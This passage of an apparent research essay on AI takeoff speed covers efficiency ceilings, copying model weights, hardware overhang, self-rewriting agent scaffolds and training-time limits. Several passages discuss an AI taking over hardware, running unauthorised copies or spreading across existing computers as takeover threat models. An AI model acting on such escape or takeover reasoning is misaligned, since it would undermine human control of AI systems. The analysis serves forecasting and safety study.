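For any fixed task and type of computer, some program uses the least arithmetic, and better software can't reduce the arithmetic below that minimum. A program that is 25 per cent efficient uses four times the minimum, so its efficiency can double only twice. In general, a program with efficiency e has log<sub>2</sub>(1/e) doublings left.

| Present efficiency | Largest possible improvement | Doublings left |
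|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 4 times | 2 |
| 1 per cent | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 0.01 per cent | 10,000 times | 13.3 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 1 million times | 19.9 |

Nobody knows which row describes today's AI, and no general method can find the most efficient program for a task. Comparing AI with the brain can show that there is room for improvement, but it can't set an upper limit, because better methods than the brain's may exist. If developers could train Mistral Large 4 with as little compute as the brain uses in thirty years by Carlsmith's central estimate, training efficiency would double a little over four times. With Byrnes's upper figure of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second and twenty years of learning, it would double about eight times. These comparisons are crude, since the model and a person learn different things.

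Software improvements have brought both small and large gains. Between about 1970 and 2001, research on compilers made typical programs only three to eight times faster, while new algorithms for simulating electrically conducting fluids brought gains of about a thousandfold. A new algorithm can replace the programmer's method, which a compiler has to keep. An AI that only tidied its own code would probably run out of improvements quickly, as Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler does, but one that found new ways to learn might improve much further. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition network to a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years, or between five and six halvings.

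Cannell offers video games as a counterexample. Programmers needed only a few years to reach nearly the full performance of each new generation of hardware, and he thinks nobody will ever make a modern game engine run on an old Atari console. The example is persuasive for games, where the task is well understood. AI researchers are still looking for the right method, so they have less reason to think they are near the limit of what their hardware can do.

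The ceiling on efficiency gains can't rule out a fast takeoff unless someone shows that the best possible program for AI research needs nearly as much compute as existing ones. Even then, the ceiling applies only to a fixed task on fixed hardware. An AI that cut its compute needs to a quarter could use the spare compute to train a larger, more capable model. The ceiling also limits the size of the gain but not its speed, so a system with two doublings of efficiency left might achieve both in a week.

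### The first system and its successors

Byrnes's estimate of a gaming computer is for a mature design, after years of work on efficiency. Cannell expects the first human-level AI to need a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a supercomputer at least as large as the one that trained GPT-4. Both could be right, since the first system to work is often larger than it needs to be.

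Byrnes thinks the first human-level system could be small. Researchers try many more ideas on small clusters than on big ones, so a university group or a start-up might find an algorithm that improves much faster with scale and take it to human level on the hardware it already has. But his main doubt about his estimate is that researchers might miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with far more compute. Large language models also already help with AI research, which makes it more likely that the first system to speed up that research substantially will be large.

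A large first system could still lead to a fast takeoff if its successors can be much smaller. Suppose it needs 10,000 chips, and better software reduces this to one chip without any loss of ability. The same cluster could then do 10,000 times as much AI research. If the first system is already within a factor of four of the minimum, shrinking it can yield at most a fourfold gain, and further growth depends on getting more chips. In 2023 Cannell counted fewer than a million suitable high-end chips in the world, too few for an AI trained on a large share of them to expand its hardware thousands of times over. By 2026, according to Lample, the largest laboratories had several hundred thousand to a million chips each. An AI could now take over far more hardware than when Cannell wrote, but one that already fills one of the largest clusters could not multiply its hardware by a thousand until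 new factories and power stations were built.

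## How size affects copying a model and running many copies

A developer can run a trained model on a second machine by copying the file that holds its parameters. The copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas a human researcher needs years to train a successor. The developer needs chips to run the copy as well as time to send the file, and for a large model the chips are usually harder to get.

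### Copying time

Copying time is file size divided by network speed. A one-terabyte file (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection. It takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, the speed of the network cards that AI data centres now use (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *fabric-lib*).

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 400 gigabits per second |
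|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 model | 250 MB | 2 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| Model with about 32 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 62 GB | 8 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| One terabyte | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 20 seconds |
| Mistral Large 4, 16 bits per parameter | 2.1 TB | 4.7 hours | 42 seconds |

If every machine with the file sends it to one new machine, the number of copies doubles each round, and ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024. For a one-terabyte file, ten rounds take about 200 seconds at the higher speed and 22 hours at the lower one.

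### Updating many copies inside a data centre

Companies already copy models routinely during reinforcement learning. One group of chips runs the model on practice tasks while another uses the results to adjust the parameters. After each adjustment, the new values have to be copied to the first group.

Many systems gather all the parameters on one chip before sending them out, so that chip's network card limits the speed. Licker and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity had each training chip send its own share directly to the chips that needed it. They moved Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, from 256 training chips to 128 others in 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size. Models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters took 1.2 to 2 seconds, so size makes little difference when many network cards send parameters at once. The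 one training chip that the team examined in detail spent most of the time reassembling parameters that training had spread over several chips and waiting for other chips to finish.

Other developers report similar speeds for their own systems. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes copying several terabytes of weights in about 2 seconds on up to thousands of chips, and *Every Step Evolves* (2025) claims that its method copies weights in less than a second, compared with minutes for common methods.

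Slow copying can waste computing time. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system whose chips were idle for up to 27 per cent of the time while they waited for new weights. The team wrote a faster transfer library and tested whether an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, could install it to speed up an existing training system. The agent cut the update time of a 30-billion-parameter model from 3.57 to 0.18 seconds, in 24.5 minutes of work, not counting time spent waiting for experiments. A second agent, which had to find its own improvements, worked for 131 minutes and reached 2.51 seconds. It found that the system was sending parameters to chips that didn't need them, but concluded that fixing this would take too much new code and be too risky to debug. This is a small example of an AI system improving the process that trains AI systems, though most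 of the gain came from an idea that people had already worked out.

Once updates are fast, speeding them up further gains little. In *When Shards Fly*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made updates of a 30-billion-parameter model 5.5 to 6.8 times faster than a standard method, but the whole training system produced only 5.5 to 6.7 per cent more text per second. This implies that updates had taken up only about 7 per cent of its time.

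### Copying over the internet

File size matters much more when the machines are far apart. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using volunteers' computers around the world. Sending each new version, a 62-gigabyte file, took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Each step took the training machines about 22 minutes, so the developers could keep the transfers from slowing training by letting volunteers continue working with slightly outdated weights.

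At the same speed, Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits per parameter would take about 8 hours to send. If each step still took 22 minutes, the volunteers' weights would be more than 20 steps out of date when they arrived. Jaghouar's team used a delay of two steps and thought that four or five might work, but had not tested longer delays.

After each step of reinforcement learning, developers can send the other machines only the parameters whose rounded values changed. Most rounded values stay the same because a single step changes the parameters so little. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this cuts the data sent by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with compression, without altering the result. A hundredfold cut would reduce the 8 hours to about 5 minutes. A machine that joins for the first time still has to download the whole file.

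Workers can also relay the file to each other. If one server sends it directly to every worker, the time grows with the number of workers. In *ECHO-2* (2026), each worker forwards pieces of the file to the next while still receiving the rest, so adding workers to the chain barely increases the total time.

Training from scratch at several distant sites is harder because the sites must combine their adjustments to all the parameters, normally after every step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the size of these adjustments as 128 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. At 590 megabits per second, each transfer takes 29 minutes, so the transfers for a 44,000-step run would take more than two years.

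A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this by letting each site train separately for many steps before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the total data sent falls by a factor of 500. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) used it to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four distant groups of chips, and communication took only 6.9 per cent of the training time. But all the data still moves in one burst, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out, so the sites need a fast connection for short periods. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads the exchange out by sending part of the model at a time, with each number stored in only 4 bits. It reports about the same training quality as the ordinary method with 400 times less bandwidth. One slow or broken site can still delay the others, and Jaghouar's team expects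 communication to become the main limit again as models grow.

### The speed of one copy

To produce one token, a chip has to read every active parameter from its memory. For a model working on a single text, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and Jiang's team describes such work as "often memory-bound". The fastest possible speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters,

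where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read per second. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second. Mistral Large 4's active parameters take up 26 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so one chip could produce at most about 300 tokens per second, and four chips reading in parallel about 1,200. If all the model's parameters were active, the limit for four chips would be about 60.

Actual speeds are lower because the chips have to exchange results many times for every token and also read the intermediate results that the model keeps for the earlier text. One way around the limit is to have a small, fast component predict the next few tokens and have the full model check them all in one reading. In Licker's tests, a component that predicted one token ahead was right about 80 per cent of the time, so each reading produced about 1.8 tokens.

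Processing one text at a time also leaves the chip's arithmetic units almost idle. A B200 can do about 250 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, but a model with 4-bit parameters needs only 4 FLOP per byte to process one text. Companies therefore process many texts together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. When Licker's team increased the batch from 2 texts to 32 on the DeepSeek-V3 model, the speed of each text fell from 78 to 36 tokens per second, but total output rose about sevenfold. A mixture of experts gains less from small batches than an ordinary model, because different texts need different experts and the chips end up reading most of the model.

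An unauthorised copy of a large model would need the same memory and chips as an authorised one, so having the file would not be enough to run it at a useful speed.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

A cluster big enough to train a model can run a great many copies of it afterwards. Let N be the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the length of the training run in seconds. At about 2N FLOP per token for running the model and 6N for training it, the whole run takes 6ND FLOP and the cluster performs 6ND/T FLOP per second. A copy that produces s tokens per second uses 2Ns FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives

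number of copies = (6ND / T) / (2Ns) = 3D / (Ts).

A "copy" in this formula is one model working on one text, and many of these can share a single stored set of parameters.

| Training tokens | Length of training | Tokens per second for each copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 100 days | 100 | 52,000 |
| 15 trillion | 50 days | 100 | 104,000 |
| 15 trillion | 100 days | 10 | 520,000 |
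| 1.4 trillion | 100 days | 100 | 4,900 |

Making a model larger does not reduce the number of copies its training cluster can run. Training a model ten times as large on the same text in the same time takes a cluster ten times as fast, and each copy then uses ten times as much arithmetic, so the number of copies stays the same. It may even increase, since developers usually train larger models on more text.

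A fixed cluster that performs F FLOP per second can run F/(2Ns) copies of a model with N active parameters, where s is the number of tokens each copy processes per second. Halving the active parameters therefore doubles the number of copies.

The formula assumes that chips use their arithmetic units as fully when running a model as when training it, but memory usually prevents this. By the rough estimate of Mistral Large 4's training compute, its 3,800 chips could produce about 39 million tokens per second, enough for 390,000 copies at 100 tokens per second each. The 4-bit version takes up 610 of the roughly 760 gigabytes of memory on four B200s, leaving about 150. If the intermediate results for one long text take 5 gigabytes, each group of four chips can hold 30 texts, and the whole cluster can work on about 28,500 at once instead of 390,000.

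Spreading one set of parameters over 64 chips leaves much more room for texts, because the parameters fill only about 5 per cent of the memory. The cluster could hold about 137,000 texts, but a B200 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so each text would get at most about 42 tokens per second. The total output would be about 5.8 million tokens per second, a seventh of what the chips' arithmetic speed allows. Shorter texts or more compact intermediate results would narrow the gap.

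A company would also need some of its chips for experiments and customers. A copy that is waiting for an experiment to finish produces nothing, although it may still occupy memory. But the estimate of 52,000 copies could also be too low, because 6ND leaves out the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, which took 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the adjustments themselves in INTELLECT-2, and because a company may own far more chips than it used to train one model. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to how many copies a cluster might run, and it doesn't show whether many weak copies can replace a stronger one.

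### Hardware overhang

Writers on takeoff were interested in the number of copies well before language models. If a new AI needs much less hardware than already exists, its developers can run many copies at once. This surplus hardware is called a hardware overhang.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common forecast that human-level AI would follow within about two decades of cheap computers as powerful as the brain. Sandberg summarised the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence, which suggested that the obstacle might be software, since it depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be run in sequence.

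If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will probably appear as soon as a rich project can afford to run it. There will be few spare computers, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build more hardware. If software is the main obstacle, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right method. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and researchers find the method 20 years after one copy became affordable. The same budget would then pay for about a thousand copies (2<sup>10</sup>) on the first day. Sandberg concluded that anyone pessimistic about software should expect a late but very sudden takeoff, and that a late and smooth one is hard to defend.

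AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) makes the same distinction. If the software arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, powerful AI systems will be rare at first.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, used the term "computing overhang" and described AIs spreading across existing computers until they outnumbered people. They also wrote that such minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones. For current models, the large population is much more plausible than the highest speeds. If people think at about 10 tokens per second, as Cannell estimates, a thousandfold speed-up means 10,000 tokens per second. To generate a single text at that speed, Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per parameter would need at least 33 B200s to read its parameters from memory fast enough, even if communication between them took no time. A millionfold speed-up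 would leave 100 nanoseconds per token. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and the model has to pass each token through many layers in sequence.

Bostrom discussed overhang at greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary that an online reading group used, a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, which summarizes a later chapter, adds that faster hardware progress would probably mean a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion.

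In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one participant objected that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for weak software, developers should already be using a lot of it before their AI reaches human level. Another suggested that the right algorithm might differ so much from earlier ones that nothing works until it is complete, or that only a human-level AI could earn the money for more hardware. The first suggestion assumes a sudden jump in the software, which itself needs explaining. The second applies mainly to small, poorly funded projects.

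Language models don't fit neatly into either of Shulman and Sandberg's cases. Developers of the largest models already use huge numbers of chips, as one would expect if hardware is the main obstacle. But training takes so much more computation than running one copy that the same chips can run tens of thousands of copies as soon as training ends, so this kind of overhang can occur without a long wait for the software.

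The reading group's objection still limits how much difference this makes. The day before a new model is ready, most of a company's other chips are probably running its predecessor. If the new model is the same size, the company can run about as many copies as before, but each copy does better work. The number of AI researchers would jump only if the predecessor could hardly do research. A developer can also use up an overhang only once.

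## How long it takes to change a model

All copies of a model have the same abilities, so once copies fill the spare hardware, further progress needs a better model. In 2008, Yudkowsky and others thought this could happen very quickly, because an AI could rewrite its own source code much as a programmer fixes a bug in an afternoon, whereas nobody can rewire a brain that way.

Code may look easier to change than brains only because today's programs are much simpler than minds. Moving charges in a memory chip isn't obviously easier than moving molecules in a brain. Programmers can change code easily because they have built languages in which one readable line stands for many machine operations. They could build these languages because they understood in detail what the machine was supposed to do. A program as complicated as a mind might have no similar level at which even an AI could easily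 change it.

An AI would still have some advantages over a human brain. A developer could copy it, try a different change on each of a thousand copies and delete the failures. The developer might also see the results of a new training method in weeks, while an experiment in educating children takes years. And the training program stays short and readable even if the trained network is large and hard to understand. But a developer who understands the training program won't necessarily know how to edit the trained network, much as an expert in child development doesn't know how to rewire an adult's brain.

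### Why nobody improves a large model by hand

Most parameters of an ordinary network take part in processing every token, and the effect of each depends on the values of many others. Changing one parameter might improve the model's answers about chemistry but make its grammar worse. The only general way to find out what a change does is to run the model on a lot of text.

Researchers can make some narrow edits to a model, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They locate the parameters that connect a subject with a fact and calculate a change that replaces the fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed up to 10,000 facts in a 6-billion-parameter model this way. Making a model a better researcher is much harder, because nobody knows what parameters a better researcher would have.

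An AI might eventually learn to predict the effects of such edits, as AI systems learned to predict how proteins fold. But it would be competing with ordinary training, which already calculates a useful direction of change for every parameter, using about three times the computation needed to run the model. For now, people improve models by training the parameters or changing the software around them.

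### Rewriting the scaffold

Editing the scaffold comes closest to the early picture of self-improvement, because a change takes effect as soon as the program restarts.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold 80 times. The underlying language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The paper's title refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the team tested each change instead.

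The first agent could run commands and edit files, but could view or replace only whole files. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. Another model read the logs of the agent's failures and proposed one improvement, which the agent added to its own code. The new version then attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. If it could still edit code, it went into the archive and attempted 50 more, and the best agents attempted another 140.

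The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. A version in which the original agent wrote all the changes reached only 39 per cent, which suggests that better agents also made better changes. However, that version cost about $10,000 to run, while the full system cost about $22,000. The team also reported repeated runs only for another, cheaper test.

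The best scaffold also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19 per cent with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the new one. A developer can therefore keep some scaffold improvements when the model changes. But on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a scaffold the system had developed with another model raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent.

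The whole SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Two rounds ran at a time, so each took roughly eight hours. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing probably accounted for most of the cost. A larger model makes each test more expensive, so model size can slow scaffold improvement even when the model's parameters stay fixed.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes scoring code edits before running them, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines the agent's source code instead of its test results. The second paper acknowledges that inspecting code does not establish what the agent can do. A faster loop may not improve the agent if it keeps bad changes.

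It is unclear how much scaffold changes can improve an agent when the model stays fixed. Zhang's best agent solved roughly as many of the 200 tasks as the best open agent people had built for the same model, which solved 51 per cent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists a later system that solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-task set, but it used a different model, so its score can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

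Later systems can also change more of themselves. Zhang's team held constant the procedure for choosing which agent to modify, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as able to edit its own improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that improvement must level off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. It hypothesizes that rewriting the scaffold can keep enlarging this set even if the model never changes, and proposes to test this by varying the scaffold while holding the model fixed. Until someone runs that test, it is more cautious to expect, as Zhang's team does, that the underlying model will limit what the agent can become.

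### Running the same model with less computation

An AI could also make a model cheaper to run without changing its abilities. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this, along with better prompts and tools, among the changes that need no new training run.

The simplest way to speed up a model is to round its parameters. A program can do this in one pass through the file, so the time grows only in proportion to the model's size, but checking whether the model has lost any knowledge takes longer. Predicting tokens in advance also speeds up a model, but someone must first train the component that makes the predictions.

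AI agents can already make some efficiency improvements in less than an hour, as Claude Opus 5 did when it installed weight-copying software that people had written.

### Fine-tuning the parameters

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 7 billion parameters to write its own training material, using a system called SEAL. The model read a short passage and wrote a list of its implications. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the passage and the list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

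Before this training, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 per cent, probably because each fact appeared in just one form. Training on the model's own lists as well raised it to 39.7 per cent.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the lists. In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested each list by fine-tuning the model on it three times, kept the best list for each passage, and trained the model to write more lists like those. After two rounds, the score was 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent the same model scored with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

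Each round required 750 small fine-tuning runs and took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. The runs were short because they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Even so, Zweiger and colleagues estimated that testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds, much longer than it takes to check the answer to a mathematics problem.

Changing one sentence of the scaffold raised the score more than twelve hours of reinforcement learning did. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4 per cent before any reinforcement learning. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 55.6 per cent.

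SEAL is a limited kind of self-improvement. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but SEAL's edits consist only of training data and settings for a fixed training method. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. A system that improved itself this way for months would need some method of preserving what it already knew.

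The computation needed to fine-tune a model on a given amount of text is proportional to its number of active parameters. One round of SEAL would take roughly a hundred times as much computation with a 700-billion-parameter model as with a 7-billion-parameter one, so it would need about 200 chips to finish in six hours. Larger projects take longer. Reinforcement learning for Mistral Large 4, for example, took three weeks.

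### Training from scratch

Some improvements, such as a new arrangement of layers, usually require training a new model from random parameters. Training time then grows much faster with model size, because developers train larger models on more text.

The earlier estimate of training compute, C = 6ND for N parameters and D training tokens, shows how much faster. The results that Hoffmann's team published in 2022 imply about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of compute, so D = 20N and

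C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N<sup>2</sup>.

On hardware that performs F FLOP per second, the run takes 120N<sup>2</sup>/F seconds. If F is 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, close to the earlier estimate for Mistral's 3,800 chips, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 41 hours to train, and one with 700 billion takes about 170 days. A model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times as long because each token needs ten times the arithmetic and there are ten times as many tokens.

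A mixture of experts needs less arithmetic for the same number of parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, divide the compute by a sparsity factor E, the ratio of total to active parameters:

C = 120N<sup>2</sup>/E.

For sparse models, the formula still assumes 20 training tokens per stored parameter, although the right way to scale such models is uncertain. Mistral Large 4 has a sparsity factor of about 20. The formula predicts that training it would take about 19 days on the same hardware, while training an ordinary model with 1.05 trillion parameters would take more than a year. Mistral actually took about two months, so it probably used more text than the formula assumes, used its chips less efficiently, or both.

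A small model is not always quick to retrain, because developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Training it on this hardware would take about 50 hours, compared with 32 minutes under the 2022 rule.

The square law holds for any fixed ratio of text to parameters, but it would fail if developers ran short of text. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that developers will be using all public human writing by 2028. If the amount of text stopped growing, a model with ten times the parameters would take only ten times as long to train, but it would also gain less from its size.

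### Why more chips can't shorten training indefinitely

Training is a series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens, average the parameter adjustments calculated from those tokens, and apply the result. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the one before, so the steps have to run in order. A developer with more chips can use larger batches and take fewer steps, but this helps only up to a point.

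The adjustments from one batch are an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, asking more people changes little. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for how much one step reduces the loss:

ΔL = ΔL<sub>max</sub> / (1 + b<sub>noise</sub>/b).

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, ΔL<sub>max</sub> is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b<sub>noise</sub> measures how much the suggested adjustments vary. A batch of size b<sub>noise</sub> gives half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch size gives two-thirds, so twice the computation makes the step only a third more effective. The critical batch size is the size at which these returns begin to diminish sharply.

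The critical batch size seems to depend much more on the amount of training text than on the number of parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that, for a given target loss and batch size, the number of steps hardly changes with model size but does change with the amount of data. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off during training, for models with both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Starting with small batches and enlarging them later reduced the smaller model's training steps by 43 per cent and gave a slightly better result.

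*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier finding that the critical batch size grows as D<sup>0.47</sup>, where D is the amount of training text. If this holds for large runs, ten times as much text allows batches about three times as large, so the number of steps still rises about 3.4-fold. A larger model that trains on more text therefore needs more sequential steps, and adding chips can't remove them.

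Communication between chips sets another limit. If a developer divides the work among more chips, each does less arithmetic but still has to exchange data, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, with the technology of 2024, this becomes a serious problem for three-month runs above about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

Their equations also show how much a developer could shorten a smaller run. If the batch size and number of layers stay the same, a model with ten times the parameters can keep about ten times as many chips busy, because each step contains ten times as much arithmetic to divide among them. But under the 2022 rule the whole run needs a hundred times as much arithmetic, so the shortest efficient run takes about ten times as long.

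Training takes time even with unlimited chips and no concern for efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its associated communication. A typical large model in their calculations has 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With 4 million tokens per batch, a 700-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 million steps, which take at least 3.5 hours.

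The table applies these limits to ordinary models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The efficient times start from the estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

| Parameters | Time at 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second | Shortest efficient run | Minimum with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 41 hours | 17 hours | 21 minutes |
| 700 billion | 170 days | 7 days | 3.5 hours |
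| 7 trillion | 47 years | 69 days | 35 hours |

These are rough figures. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates of the largest possible run could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, which would change the efficient times by a factor of about 3 to 10. Sparse models may be harder to spread over many chips, since each expert sees only part of the batch. Faster connections, larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers could shorten the times.

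Training the 700-billion-parameter model in a week would take about 25 times as many chips as Mistral used, or roughly 95,000. Lample says the largest companies have several times that many. Communication delays therefore don't rule out training a new large model every week, but each run would occupy chips that a company could otherwise use for research.

### How long training runs take now

In March 2025 Forethought estimated that a leading model took about three months to train and that one to two years passed between leading models. Training was therefore a small part of the cycle, and research, preparation and testing presumably took up most of the rest. If AI systems did that work much faster, training would take up a larger share. Forethought's simple growth models suggest that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

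Developers have been making their training runs longer, which lets them train larger models on the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the length of leading runs grows about 1.4-fold a year and would reach a year around 2029, with a 90 per cent range from 2026 to 2036.

A developer that starts a very long training run commits to methods and chips that soon become outdated. Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the longest sensible run. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date, and chips and methods improve exponentially at rate g. A run that starts a time t before that date has longer to train when t is larger, but its technology is only e<sup>−gt</sup> times as good as what is available on that date. Its effective compute is proportional to t × e<sup>−gt</sup>, which is greatest when t = 1/g.

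If chips and methods together become three times as effective every year, the best length for a training run is about 11 months. If AI research made them twice as effective every month, the best length would be about six weeks. Faster progress would give developers a reason to retrain more often. But on a fixed cluster, a six-week run provides less than a seventh of the arithmetic of an 11-month run. Under the 2022 rule, the new model would have to be little more than a third of the size, unless better methods reduced the arithmetic needed for each parameter.

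## Whether improvements found on small models work on large ones

Developers usually try a new idea on a small model first to save computation. Under the 2022 rule, a model with a thousandth of the parameters takes a millionth of the arithmetic to train, so hardware that needs 170 days to train a model with 700 billion parameters needs about 15 seconds to train one with 700 million. The size of the largest model therefore hardly slows research down if results from small models hold for large ones, but slows it a great deal if researchers must test each idea at full size.

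Developers can also test in stages. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas. It tests each of them with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run, then the best 100 with a hundredth each and the best 10 with a tenth each. Each stage uses as much compute as one full run, so the whole search uses as much as three full runs instead of 1,000. But an idea that helps only large models will fail in the first stage, so the company will never test it on a large model.

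### Automated research on small models

In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent do this kind of small-scale research for two days. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent could edit the code that trains a small language model. It ran each experiment for a fixed time, checked a single measure of quality and used the results to plan further changes. In 700 experiments it found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11 per cent faster.

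The small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24. Pages for other developers' versions of the same designs list 286 million parameters for the first (*d12_optimized_286m_seed1*) and 1.38 billion for the second (*nanochat-d24* (2026)). The improvements thus worked on a model about five times the size, which is encouraging but is little evidence of whether they would work on one a thousand times the size.

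Karpathy expects all the leading companies to have many agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He acknowledged that this is more complex at scale, since his agent had only 630 lines of Python to work on, but called the remaining work "just engineering". Some critics replied that companies have automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Those systems mostly pick changes at random or by imitating evolution, whereas Karpathy's agent could write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. Even a better search helps improve large models only if the changes it finds on small models also work on large ones.

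Agents may also stop finding improvements on the small model itself. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The research organisation METR (2026) considers such contests useful for comparing agents' contributions with people's progress over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that in METR's tests on this task, agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so a better agent or setup might keep finding improvements for longer.

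Anthropic similarly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model. According to the company, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This skill is useful because faster code lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips.

However, the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. A model that speeds up a small training program 52-fold can't necessarily do the same for a company's main training code, which engineers have already worked hard to optimise. The task also doesn't test whether a model can invent a learning method that still helps on much larger models, and it covers only one part of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex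 debugging.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Researchers have better evidence that training settings transfer across a wide range of model sizes. One important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so the same small change to every parameter has a larger effect on its output. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make training unstable for a wide one.

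In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to adjust the initial parameters and learning rates to the width of each layer. With the most common training method, for example, making an inner layer ten times wider means dividing its learning rate by ten. They chose settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times the size. The larger model beat OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and finding the settings took only 7 per cent as much compute as training it.

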